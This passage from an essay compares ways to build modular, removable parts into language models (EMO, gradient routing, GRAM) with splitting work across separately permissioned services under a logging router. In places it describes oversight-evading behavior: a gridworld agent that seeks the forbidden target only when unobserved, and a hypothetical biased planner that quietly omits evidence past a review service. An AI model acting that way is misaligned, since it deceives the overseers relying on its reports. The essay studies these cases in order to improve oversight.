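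These good scores don't show that the modules work, because the accuracy figures are for the whole network, and Qi and colleagues briefly retrained the smaller classifiers they built from modules. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) tested MwT's modules without the retraining. Classifiers assembled from them averaged 47.9% accuracy on one combination of network and dataset, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network.

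Their own method, MODA, needs no extra networks. It applies similar penalties directly to the activations in each layer and adds a third penalty that keeps total activity low, so that neurons with only a marginal role in a class stop activating. Its modules reached 94.5% in the same test and contained, on average, 2.7% of the network's weights each.

Even these modules share a large part. Pairs of modules overlapped by more than 99% in the first three convolutional layers, but by less than 0.15% in the last three. The early layers detect edges and corners, which the network needs to recognize every class. Utility classes pose the same problem in software, and MODA handles it as the developers of the real microservices did, by giving each module a copy of the shared part.

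Both methods rely on a fixed list of classes, which a language model doesn't have. Other researchers have tried to encourage modules without such a list. Filan and colleagues penalized poor clusterability during training, or started training from weights that were already clustered, and got more clusterable MLPs with little loss of accuracy. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) reports modular networks for many simple tasks. It suggests that ordinary networks are less modular than brains because rearranging the neurons within a layer doesn't change the training loss, so training doesn't bring related neurons together.

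Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a penalty that discourages clusters from interacting, which is closer to what software engineers mean by low coupling. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports that this produced smaller circuits, meaning that each behavior depended on less of the network, but that the clusters didn't become more specialized in particular tasks. The penalty can apparently create boundaries between clusters without controlling what each cluster learns. An overseer who wants virology knowledge in a known cluster has to influence that as well.

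### Sorting experts by document

A mixture of experts already has partitions, so it's a natural place to try this. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, first clustered tokens by the experts the router chose for them in an ordinary mixture. The clusters included prepositions, proper names, definite articles and forms of "to be". It's as if the shop's developers had put all the code that adds numbers in one service and all the code that compares them in another. Nearly every document needs most of the experts, so removing many of them affects nearly everything the model does.

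One remedy is to assign subjects to experts in advance. FlexOlmo, for example, trains experts on separate, predefined bodies of text and then merges them. Wang and colleagues object that this requires subject labels for all the training data, and that a fixed list of subjects limits what the model can learn.

EMO, which they released in May 2026, uses documents instead of labels. Tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so EMO makes them share a pool of experts:

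1. The router calculates how strongly each token in the document favors each expert, and averages these preferences over the document.
2. The experts with the highest averages form the document's pool.
3. Each token uses the eight experts it favors most within the pool.

The model has 127 experts that the router can choose from and one that is always active. The size of the pool varies at random from document to document, so the model learns to work with any number of experts. Training a mixture normally includes a penalty for using some experts much more than others. When the penalty covers only a few documents at a time, it pushes tokens from the same document toward different experts. Wang and colleagues avoided this by balancing expert use over many documents at once.

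They compared EMO with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model of the same size. Each has 14 billion weights, about 1 billion of which are active for each token, and was trained on a trillion tokens. For each subject in two collections of exam questions, the researchers used sample questions to find the most relevant experts and then deleted the rest. With 25% of the experts left, EMO's score fell by about 1 percentage point and the ordinary model's by about 10. With 12.5% left, the scores fell by about 3 and 15 points, respectively.

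The experts in EMO seem to divide by subject, with clusters that include health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. The researchers also measured how similar the pattern of expert use was between pairs of subjects. Similarity was above 0.6 for most pairs in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers. The early layers showed little division in either model, much like the early layers of MODA's image networks.

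Wang and colleagues describe the complete EMO model as matching the ordinary one. That is roughly right, but the EMO model scored lower on four of the five sets of tests.

| Test, with every expert available | Ordinary mixture | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 42.4 | 42.8 |
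| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K, school math problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

These results also provide some evidence that the structure has to come from training. The ordinary model still declined sharply when its experts were chosen by a much more elaborate method, while EMO did well with either method. Applying the pool rule only in a final phase of training produced signs of modularity but worked less well than using it from the start.

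For an overseer, the main limitation is that the researchers tested how well a subject's experts work without the others, but not what happens when that subject's experts are removed. Even if EMO answers medical questions well with 32 experts, the other 96 may still contain plenty of medical knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that a developer could switch off the gambling experts in a children's app, or restrict access to the biomedical ones, but they leave this for future work.

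The effect of changing one part also depended on the rest of the model. The researchers trained a group of 32 experts further on its own, then put it back into the model. The full model improved but still did worse than the group alone. Testing only the separate group would have overstated how well it worked in the full model.

### Controlling which weights a text can change

For removal to work, developers need some control over where the model learns a subject. DEMix, from 2021, gives every subject its own expert in each layer and runs only the expert that matches the text. Disabling the virology expert should then give something like a model that never studied virology. But this works only if all the virology text is labeled, because the other experts will learn from any that isn't.

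In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) kept the whole network running and restricted only the learning, by setting some of gradient descent's changes to the weights to zero. The network can still use everything it knows to process a text about viruses, but what it learns from that text goes mostly into weights that the developers have chosen.

They first tried gradient routing on a small model that writes children's stories. They wanted it to forget stories that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to the model, routed the learning from selected words in those stories to these neurons, and deleted them after training. When every such story had a label, data filtering, which leaves the stories out of training, was the most robust method. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed the subject more thoroughly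 than filtering did, but made the model worse at other stories. DEMix removed nothing unless the labels were complete.

Cloud and colleagues attribute the result to what they call absorption. Training on labeled stories creates useful features in the reserved neurons. Those neurons also run when the network processes an unlabeled story about a forest, and help it predict the words. This makes the remaining errors smaller, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn about forests. In DEMix, the reserved expert doesn't run on unlabeled stories, so it can't absorb anything from them.

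They then routed 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", into 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on general text, and the model needed a short period of further training before it worked properly again. After that training and an attempt to reteach it virology from two examples, its loss was still 0.18 higher than originally on virology but only 0.03 higher on general text. Virology was more localized than it first appeared, but an engineer would not accept a software module if switching it off broke the rest of the system.

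Gradient routing can also separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained a program to move around a small grid containing a diamond, which it should reach, and a ghost, which it should avoid. The trainers could see which one it reached in only some games, and the program could tell which games those were. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when the trainers could see and to seek it when they couldn't. Gradient routing put the two behaviors into separate modules, and switching off the ghost module steered the program toward diamonds whether or not the trainers could see. This worked even when they could see only 1% of outcomes. However, the setting is very simple, and the method depends on the remaining module behaving sensibly on its own.

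Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reduced the damage from deletion by adding a second rule. When the network reads a text that definitely doesn't concern the restricted subject, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network has to learn to manage without them. For biology, the rules are:

| Text | Weights that run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
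| Labeled as another subject | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

They trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Setting those weights to zero made the model worse at predicting biology articles than a model trained without any articles labeled as biology. It was even worse at this than a model trained without biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science articles, yet it retained more of the three neighboring subjects. Articles in other categories often contain some biology, and absorption probably explains why the reserved weights learned much of it. The loss of general knowledge was equivalent to training with 5% or 6% less computation.

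They measured leakage more directly with stories in English and Spanish. In one run, 144 million tokens of Spanish were unlabeled. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% had leaked into the remaining weights. Across models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger models had less leakage.

Biology was also hard to restore. Retraining the model to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology, the same number as for the stricter form of filtering. It took 13 million for RMU, a method that suppresses a subject after training. None of these methods prevents someone from pasting the missing information into a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their model to be vulnerable to that.

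### Several removable subjects in one model

A company with vetted virologists, security researchers and nuclear engineers among its customers would want to control several subjects separately. Roland and colleagues published a method for this in July 2026, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a full-size MLP, the core, and one small additional MLP for each restricted subject. The layer adds their outputs:

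h<sub>out</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> m<sub>i</sub> E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>)

Here h<sub>in</sub> is the input vector to every MLP in the layer, and E<sub>i</sub>(h<sub>in</sub>) is the output of MLP i. The switch m<sub>i</sub> is 1 if that MLP is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The labels, rather than a router, determine which modules are on during training, and the operator chooses them afterwards.

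Training follows two rules, depending on the batch:

- On general text, the core runs and learns. With probability p<sub>cr</sub>, one module chosen at random also runs and learns.
- On text about a restricted subject, the core and the subject's module both run. The module always learns, but the core, along with attention and everything else that the subjects share, learns only with probability p<sub>as</sub>.

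The researchers measured the results by a compute ratio. They recorded how an ordinary model's loss fell during training and fitted a curve to it, L(s) = A(s + s<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−α</sup>, where s is the number of training steps and A, s<sub>0</sub> and α are constants. Reading the curve backwards gives L<sup>−1</sup>(ℓ), the number of steps the ordinary model needs to reach a loss of ℓ. The compute ratio is then:

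CR = L<sup>−1</sup>(loss of the modular model) / L<sup>−1</sup>(final loss of the ordinary model)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. If GRAM with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did at step 7,000, its ratio for virology is 0.7. An overseer wants a ratio near 1 for subjects whose modules are on and a low ratio for subjects whose modules are off.

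The most complete figures come from a 26-million-weight model trained on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had modules, including alien encounters. Given the start of a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small glowing alien when the alien module was on and about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

| Method | General stories (higher is better) | Topics kept (higher is better) | Topics removed (lower is better) | Removed topics after retraining (lower is better) |
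|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

Filtering required five separate models, one without any of the four topics and four that each kept one topic. GRAM nearly matched all five with a single model. MaxEnt, which is meant to suppress a topic after ordinary training, lost nearly all its effect when the researchers retrained the model on a few stories. DEMix scored low on the removed topics only because it performed badly on everything. It has no core, so each expert had to learn basic English from its own share of the stories.

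A ratio of 0.77 is consistent with the topic having been removed, because much of what a small model learns from any story is ordinary grammar and vocabulary, which it can also learn from the other 44 topics.

Both probabilities affected results on the same stories. When p<sub>as</sub> was 0, the core never learned from the four topics, and the ratio was 0.69 for removed topics and 0.88 for kept ones. When p<sub>as</sub> was 1, the core always learned from them, and the ratios rose to 0.89 and 1.04. Better isolation made the model somewhat worse at the topics it was supposed to keep. When p<sub>cr</sub> was 0, the core did well alone but got worse when a module was on, because the modules had never trained on general stories. When p<sub>cr</sub> was 1, the core came to depend on the modules, and its ratio fell to 0.79 when they were all off.

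### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The more realistic test used a model with 800 million weights. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. The restricted data was about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The core data included general papers in the same format as the restricted ones so that a module couldn't score well just by learning what a scientific paper looks like.

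Each module was a tenth as wide as the core. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on the general data, the kept subjects and the removed subjects, and it used a fifth of the training computation. The researchers tried to restore each removed subject by retraining on about half a million tokens. The retraining mostly reversed MaxEnt's suppression, but GRAM resisted it about as well as filtering did.

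In this test p<sub>as</sub> was 0.5, so the core learned from about half the virology batches. The web pages used to train the core presumably also contained some virology, because the labels applied to whole datasets. Turning the module off therefore removes only what the module added, and the core still has some knowledge of viruses.

LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished model, did about as well as GRAM. Roland and colleagues trained a model on the core data alone, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each subject. This arrangement is simpler than GRAM, and its boundary is more conventional because text labeled as virology never changes the core. At 100 million weights, the researchers also built GRAM with adapters in place of MLPs, and trained MLPs on top of a frozen core. The kind of module hardly mattered, so the differences between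 the methods come from the training procedure.

In these experiments, GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same when the other three modules were on, while the adapters interfered with each other. This could be useful because four modules allow 16 combinations, though that also means more versions to test. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.

GRAM's other advantage appears when labels are missing. The researchers removed half the labels from the training data for a model with 400 million weights. On unlabeled text, GRAM ran and trained the whole model, while filtering and the adapters treated the text as general data. With all four modules off, GRAM had a ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives, where a lower ratio means better removal. On general text GRAM was slightly worse, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

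This is the strongest evidence for building boundaries in from the start, but it has two qualifications. The researchers got good results only after shrinking each module from about 10% of the MLP's width to 1.25%. Also, a developer with half the labels would probably train a classifier to supply the rest, rather than treat every unlabeled virology paper as harmless.

The last experiment compared models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, with only virology switched on. Larger models lost more performance on the removed subjects, while their performance on general text and virology stayed close to normal. This held for GRAM, filtering and the adapters. At 5 billion weights, GRAM did better on virology than expected, but Roland and colleagues attribute this to a change in how they combined updates from different batches. They trained only one model per method at each of the two largest sizes.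 The largest openly released models are over 200 times the size of the biggest model they tested.

They list other limits. Some subjects overlap too much for any method to separate them cleanly. For example, much of the knowledge needed to make a vaccine is also relevant to making a weapon. GRAM would complicate an already difficult training process, so companies may prefer not to use it. It's also unknown whether the separation would survive the further training that turns a model into an assistant. All the main results measure how well a model predicts text, which is only indirect evidence about whether it could help someone grow a virus.

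### Whether filtering is enough

A developer may not need a module for a dangerous ability that nobody should have. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content out of the training data token by token, so that a mostly harmless page could stay. One version let the model read the medical tokens but didn't train it to predict them, and the other replaced them with a placeholder.

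Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, did about as well as random guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on other subjects. With placeholders, it predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Removing whole documents reduced the equivalent computation by a factor of only about 30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew. These figures aren't directly comparable with GRAM's ratios, because the studies used different subjects and calculated the ratios differently. They still suggest that careful filtering can remove far more than the filtering in the GRAM experiments did.

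Missing labels are also a problem for token filtering. Rathi and Radford found that a classifier with imperfect labels could still be effective if it removed tokens more readily, though this also removed some harmless text. They also found that a model trained on filtered data learned to refuse medical questions better than one trained on unfiltered data.

A clear disadvantage of filtering is that the company with the vetted virologists would need a separate model for them. A removable module makes sense mainly when some people should have the ability and others shouldn't. Shilov et al. and Roland et al. both propose this use.

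### How built-in modules compare with the billing service

Building boundaries in during training does most for the ability to switch a part off. The other three requirements are harder to meet.

| Requirement | MwT and MODA | EMO | Gradient routing and GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the part | A list of kernels or neurons | Experts that share a subject | Weights in a known place, with a known subject |
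| Test it alone | Yes for MODA; MwT's modules need retraining | Yes, as a smaller model | Only together with the core |
| Switch it off | Removes the answer, but other modules keep what they share | Untested for removing a subject | Yes, with some knowledge left in the core |
| See what crosses its boundary | One score per class | Which experts ran | Whether the module is on, and unlabeled vectors |

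A reviewer still can't read GRAM's virology module like the code of a billing service. But unlike a cluster found after training, the module comes with a record of its origins. The reviewer can examine the virology papers used to train it, although this record is incomplete because, with p<sub>cr</sub> above zero, the module also learns from some general text. The reviewer can also compare the model's answers with the module on and off to learn about what it contributes, even though the module can't do anything without the core.

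Switching the module off is also more reliable than asking the model to refuse, because the operator controls the switch and no prompt can turn the module back on. When Roland and colleagues gradually increased the module's weight from zero to one, the model's knowledge of the subject returned while its performance on general text stayed the same.

The boundary is much weaker than a software interface. In the 800-million-weight model, the virology module reads 1,600 numbers and adds 1,600 more in each of 24 layers, for every token. An overseer could log all these numbers but wouldn't know what any of them meant. The core can use them in any way it has learned, and the module isn't limited to answering particular requests.

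Cloud and colleagues suggest watching how strongly a module activates, which might reveal that a model is using an ability it shouldn't need. Wang and colleagues suggest something similar for EMO, where a math question that activates creative writing experts might deserve a closer look. An overseer could use either method to decide when to investigate, but not to find out what the module had contributed.

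Training may be able to give some of the numbers a meaning. Cloud and colleagues trained a language model so that most of what it learned from predicting the word "California" had to go through a single position in the residual stream. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that position also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, and increasing its value made the model write about California. This is like labeling one column of the shared, undocumented database. GRAM does not assign meanings to positions in this way, and its modules can write to all 1,600 of them.

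## The view that the system should be split, not the network

If 1,600 unlabeled numbers in every layer are too many to oversee, developers can leave the network whole and divide the work among several models. One model searches the web, another writes code, another checks the result, and ordinary software carries written messages between them. The developers choose the boundaries, as they did for the online shop, so they don't have to find one inside a network or train one into it, as GRAM does.

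### From AI services to open agencies

Drexler (2019) set out this view in *Reframing Superintelligence*, before large language models were in wide use. He argued that people want services from AI, such as translation, aircraft design or theorem proving. He was responding to the many people who worried about advanced AI and pictured a single agent that had its own goals and kept improving itself. He also argued that a large enough pool of services would amount to general intelligence, as long as one of the services developed new ones. He called this Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS.

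He borrowed openly from software engineering. A high-level service works by calling narrower ones, and its function and interface matter more than its internals. He also warned against starting with one all-purpose system and asking how to divide it, because in practice structure comes from putting components together. Stevens and colleagues had found much the same with finished programs, and attempts to cluster trained networks have given little reason to disagree.

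Drexler's safety argument is mostly about what information each service receives. He thought it unwise to rely on being able to interpret a neural network's internals. But if a component never receives some information, in training or in use, it can't pass that information on, however it encodes its messages. Developers can also monitor which services a system calls. A system that organizes food production will naturally call services for cooking and delivery, but a call to a service for synthesizing neurotoxins should trigger a warning.

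In a later essay, Drexler adapted the idea to language models and called the result an open agency. It works like a human institution. Some models propose plans, others criticize them, and others carry out the chosen plan in limited steps, with budgets and schedules. Most proposals are discarded. The plans have to be written out so that the systems that execute them can use them, and a poorly explained plan is likely to be rejected.

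*Open agency* describes roles, though, not the systems that fill them. Drexler says explicitly that one large model could fill every role.

His more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* argues that the structure can be trustworthy even if no single component is. It addresses the worry about collusion between components by pointing out that critics and monitors have opposing jobs, different training and limited ways to communicate. Whether safe parts can still add up to an unsafe whole is a separate problem.

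Factored cognition divides the thinking itself into much smaller pieces. Ought, a research organization, began testing this around 2018 with human volunteers, who each saw only a small part of a problem and passed on a written answer. Ought hoped that if every step was small enough to check, people could trust an answer too complicated for any of them to check as a whole.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) describes an extreme version with language models. A system called MAKER solved a Towers of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of disks from one peg to another in a million steps without an error. It treated each step as a separate subtask and took votes on the answer until one was far enough ahead. But the steps in this puzzle are all of the same kind, and few real jobs divide so neatly.

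Other designs separate the model that proposes something from whatever checks it. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad sketched one such design, later replacing it with Safeguarded AI, a program at the British research funder ARIA. Its central idea is that a powerful model should supply a proof that its proposal meets a written safety specification. A much simpler program can then check the proof without trusting the model. The difficult part is writing the specification and describing the world accurately enough for the proof to be meaningful.

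There is also a commercial case for using many small models. Researchers at Nvidia argued in 2025 that most of the calls an AI agent makes to a model are narrow and repetitive, so a small specialized model can handle them at a fraction of the cost. Such a model is also closer to what Drexler described in 2019 than a general model assigned a specialized role.

### Why the software analogy is closest here

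Two models on separate servers are services in the software engineer's sense. They have separate memories, and neither can read the other's residual stream. If all communication between them goes through ordinary software, that software can log each message, check its format, and block it. It can also give the models different permissions, such as letting the search model use the web but not the coding model. The coding model can't gain web access by being persuaded that it needs it, because the permission is set outside the model.

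But a format is only part of an interface. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) argue in *Specifications* that engineers can build modular, reliable systems because they specify what each component should do (the statement specification) and how to tell whether it has done it (the solution specification).

"Solve x³ − x = 0" has a clear meaning, and anyone can check an answer by substituting it back into the equation. A user who asks "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" might mean Venice, California, and Paris, Texas, and the question provides no way to check the answer.

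Software components often have specifications that are easy to test. For example, a database has an optimizer that looks for a faster way to run each search. It must never change the results, and developers can check this by running the search with and without the optimization. It's much harder to write a test like that for a component whose job is to produce a sensible research plan.

Many models can now return their answers in a fixed format, such as a list of named fields. Stoica and colleagues note that this mostly settles the syntax of the answers, not their meaning. If the format has a field called "confidence", the model will put a number in it, but the number may not mean much.

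They also suggest finding ambiguous requests by generating several answers and checking whether they differ. If a user asks for a program that counts the word "The" in a file, only some versions may also count "the". Showing the user the difference prompts them to say which they meant. Developers could use the same method on the requests that one service sends another.

### A research assistant in four services

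Suppose a city council wants to know whether rents have risen faster in neighborhoods with more vacation rentals. A single agent could search for data, analyze it and write the answer in one long conversation. The council's developers instead split the job into four services.

| Service | May receive | May send | May use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | The council's question, search records, results and reviews | Search queries, coding tasks and a draft answer | Nothing outside the system |
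| Search | A query of up to 200 characters | Up to ten records, each with a title, date, address, excerpt and any data file | The web, but only to read it |
| Coding | A task and the data files it needs | A program and a table of results, or an error | A sealed computer with no internet |
| Review | The question, draft, sources, program and results | "Accept" or "reject", with reasons | A second sealed computer, to rerun the program |

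An ordinary program, the router, carries the messages. It logs each one and refuses any that break the rules in the table.

Suppose the coding service finds that the rent data has no figures for 2019. A single agent with web access might download some from the first site that has them, but the coding service can only report an error. The planning service then has to send a new query, and the log records where the missing figures came from.

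How does this compare with the billing service?

Splitting the system helps least with inspection. A reviewer can read the router's code, the permissions and the instructions given to each model, which together determine what each service is allowed to do. But these don't show how the planning model chooses a plan. To learn that, the reviewer would have to examine the network itself, which is still difficult.

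Testing goes much better, because developers can give the coding service hundreds of tasks with known answers and send the review service programs with deliberate mistakes. Drexler adds that testing a component separately is less ambiguous than testing the same ability inside an agent that has its own goals and perhaps a reason to deceive. But a model can respond differently to the same request, so each test needs several runs. The developers' test tasks may also be clearer than the ones the planning service writes.

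The council can switch off the search service at any time, and the other three services will keep working with the files they have. This cuts off the system's access to the web, but its models retain what they learned from the web in training. The planning model may have learned enough about vacation rentals to answer without searching. For the same reason, switching off a virology service would achieve little if the planning service ran on a general model that had learned virology. The developers would need a model without that knowledge, which would again require data filtering or removable modules.

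The design's main strength is its log, which records everything that passes between the services, nearly all of it in English, code or tables that a person can read. None of the methods for dividing a single network gives a record nearly as complete and readable.

### General models in narrow jobs

Each of the four services still contains an opaque network. Drexler answered in 2019 that people can know the limits of a system's knowledge without knowing how it works. He expected those limits to be fairly tight, because training a system for one task would leave out abilities that the task didn't need. A vision system, for example, would reliably be unable to prove theorems.

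The technology developed differently. Companies now usually train one huge model on an enormous range of material and then adapt it to particular jobs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of it but argues that the report neglected these foundation models. A commenter on the version posted to LessWrong, an online forum, goes further and sees a trend toward one huge system that acts as a unified entity, rather than millions of separate AIs.

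Drexler's point about roles is a fair reply, since a general model can still do a narrow job behind a narrow interface. But it leaves his original safety argument much weaker. A component still can't pass on what it doesn't have, but a general model has learned a great deal from its training data. The argument holds up better for information that isn't in that data. If the council has confidential records about tenants and the router never sends them to the search service, the search service can't leak them, however capable its model is.

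Using one model for all four jobs also makes mistakes harder to catch. If the coding model misunderstands how to adjust rents for inflation, a review model with the same weights may well misunderstand it too and accept the result. In Anchan and Sen's theory of multi-agent systems, the benefit of asking several models depends on how often they fail together. Models from different companies would probably share fewer mistakes, though they have learned from much of the same text.

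### What a written message can leave out

The router's log records what the services sent, but not why. Even if a model writes out its reasoning, the written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Suppose the planning model is biased toward the conclusion that vacation rentals don't affect rents. It could send 20 reasonable queries, all worded in ways that find studies supporting that conclusion. Every message would have the right format, and every source would be genuine. The review service would receive only the studies the search service found, so it might not detect that others were missing.

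Defenders of an open agency can reply that it doesn't depend on models giving their real reasons. The overseer judges the plan itself, ideally by comparing it with plans from other models. A second planning model with no access to the first one's queries might find the missing studies.

This is a good reply when the work can be judged on its merits. The review service can rerun the coding service's program, and the coding model's reasoning doesn't matter. The reply is much less convincing when the problem is something a plan leaves out, because somebody has to notice the omission.

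### Whether one model does better than several

Anyone who splits a job between models should expect to lose something in the messages. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make this precise. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single model has in its context, and M the messages that a multi-agent system produces from C. Then:

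I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single model that makes perfect use of its context should therefore do at least as well as one that sees only the messages. This is a problem for oversight because the short, simple messages that are easiest to check are also likely to leave more out.

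Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require combining several facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. They gave each system the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. One of the multi-agent systems was a pipeline in which a planner broke the question into steps, a series of workers handled them, and a final model combined the results.

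With 500 thinking tokens, the single model averaged 39.0% and the pipeline 37.6%. With 100, the pipeline was ahead, 36.4% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because the models could hardly reason with so few tokens. They report that at every larger budget, a single model was either the best system or statistically tied with it. The single model also used fewer thinking tokens.

These models are well behind today's best, and the gap at 500 tokens is small. A council that wanted a readable log might willingly accept a loss of 1.4 percentage points to get one.

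*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) similarly concludes that when a system's agents all use the same model, one model can take each role in turn in a long conversation and do about as well. Whether combining different models is worth the trouble of coordinating them remains open.

However, no real model makes perfect use of its context. Accuracy tends to fall as a conversation gets longer, and a new agent that starts from a short summary avoids this. Anchan and Sen compare the two costs in a simple model of an agent checking a ledger, one transaction at a time. The task description is 1,000 tokens, and each transaction adds 400. If the context contains c tokens, the chance of getting a step right is e<sup>−g</sup>, where:

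g = 0.002 + 0.000005c

An agent that has just started fails about 1% of the time. By the 100th transaction, a single agent has 41,000 tokens in its context and fails 19% of the time. The alternative is to replace the agent after every five transactions and give the new one a 300-token summary. Each handoff adds 0.02 to the total of the g values, which is roughly a 2% chance of losing something essential. Multiplying the chances for all the steps and handoffs gives the chance of completing the whole ledger without a mistake:

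| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent after every five |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 92% | 91% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible rather than measuring them. They then ran a real ledger task, measured how quickly one language model's accuracy declined and how much a handoff hurt performance, and predicted that splitting the job would start to help at about ten transactions. The split version did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. They didn't test fewer than 20, so the exact point where splitting starts to help is unconfirmed, and the experiment covered only one model and one task.

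It also matters who designs the split. Anchan and Sen cite a comparison in which six frameworks that design multi-agent systems automatically almost always did worse than self-consistency, or asking one model the same question several times and taking the most common answer. Self-consistency often cost less than a tenth as much. On one task with a lot of context, the automated frameworks also failed, but a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5.

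*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) is more favorable to multi-agent systems. It also points out that when researchers compare the resources systems use, they usually count calculations and rarely the time spent moving data in and out of memory. Two systems with equal budgets by one measure may have quite different ones by another.

On the current evidence, a single model is the better default for short problems, but a well-designed split can do much better on long ones. The council's rent study would probably be long enough for a well-designed split to have a chance of doing better.

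### Services that have to change together

Software engineers call a badly split system a distributed monolith. Its services run separately but depend on each other so much that developers have to change and deploy them together. If the shop can't offer gift wrapping without updating the order, shipping and billing services on the same day, it has the overhead of network calls without much independence between the services.

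The research assistant could easily end up this way. The simplest way to coordinate the four models is to send each of them the whole conversation so far. This might improve the answers, since less gets lost between services. But then any service can depend on anything that another has written, even a passing remark. This is the same problem as with shared storage. By Stevens and colleagues' formula, a transcript of 25 items creates 300 possible paths between the four services. The log would still be complete, but it would be much harder to work out which message had affected which decision.

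Updates can cause trouble even if the messages stay short. Suppose the developers have tuned the review service to catch the coding model's usual mistakes. They then replace the coding model with a better one, which makes fewer mistakes but different ones. The interface and the review service haven't changed, but the service's old test results no longer show how well it will catch mistakes. If all four services use the same company's model, one update changes all of them at once.

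Some companies have gone back to a monolith. Segment, which collects data about its clients' customers and forwards it to other companies' tools, had built a separate service for each tool. In 2018, it described merging more than a hundred of these services back into one program. The services had come to depend on different versions of the same shared code, and keeping them running took up most of three engineers' time.

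In 2023, Amazon's Prime Video reported that it had cut the running costs of a tool for monitoring video quality by over 90%, largely by moving the tool's components into a single process. The components had been passing video frames to each other through online storage, and Amazon was paying for every transfer. Both companies had put boundaries in places where the drawbacks outweighed the benefits, but neither case shows that services are a bad idea in general, and Amazon's involved only one tool.

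Segment acknowledged that after its merger, a bug affecting one destination could crash the service for all of them. A company that merged the council's four services into one agent would face a similar tradeoff. It would avoid the overhead of the handoffs, and the answers might be just as good. But the coding model would have access to the web, with no router to refuse its requests.

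## Which coupling and cohesion measures carry over to neural networks

Lost working time and high bills showed Segment and Prime Video that their boundaries were in the wrong places. Anyone who divides a network would like an earlier warning, ideally from a score. Software engineering's coupling and cohesion scores are only moderately reliable even for software, and they are calculated from things like dependencies and recorded calls, which may not have equivalents in a network.

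The table gives a verdict on each of those ingredients. "In use" means researchers have tried the counterpart on trained networks, and "Proposal" means the counterpart is still mostly an idea.

| Software measure | Nearest counterpart in a network | Status | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency edge | Size of a weight | In use | Misleading unless corrected for scale |
| Runtime call | Two neurons being active together | In use | Suggests groups but doesn't show dependence |
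| Runtime call | Effect on the rest of changing one part | In use | The best counterpart, though it can miss backups |
| Use case | A set of prompts | In use | Carries over, blind spots included |
| Use-case purity | Mix of subjects that activate a module | Proposal | Carries over if weighted by activity |
| Balance of sizes | Number of neurons or weights in each module | In use | Carries over as a check, not as a goal |
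| Co-change | What else changes after fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) | Proposal | Works better for behavior than for weights |
| Interface number | Perhaps the dimension of what passes between parts, or the loss from cutting it | Proposal | No direct counterpart |

Overall scores such as TurboMQ add up dependency edges, so they can't be more reliable than those edges. MwT's Jaccard measures avoid this problem by ignoring weights, but they measure overlap rather than dependence.

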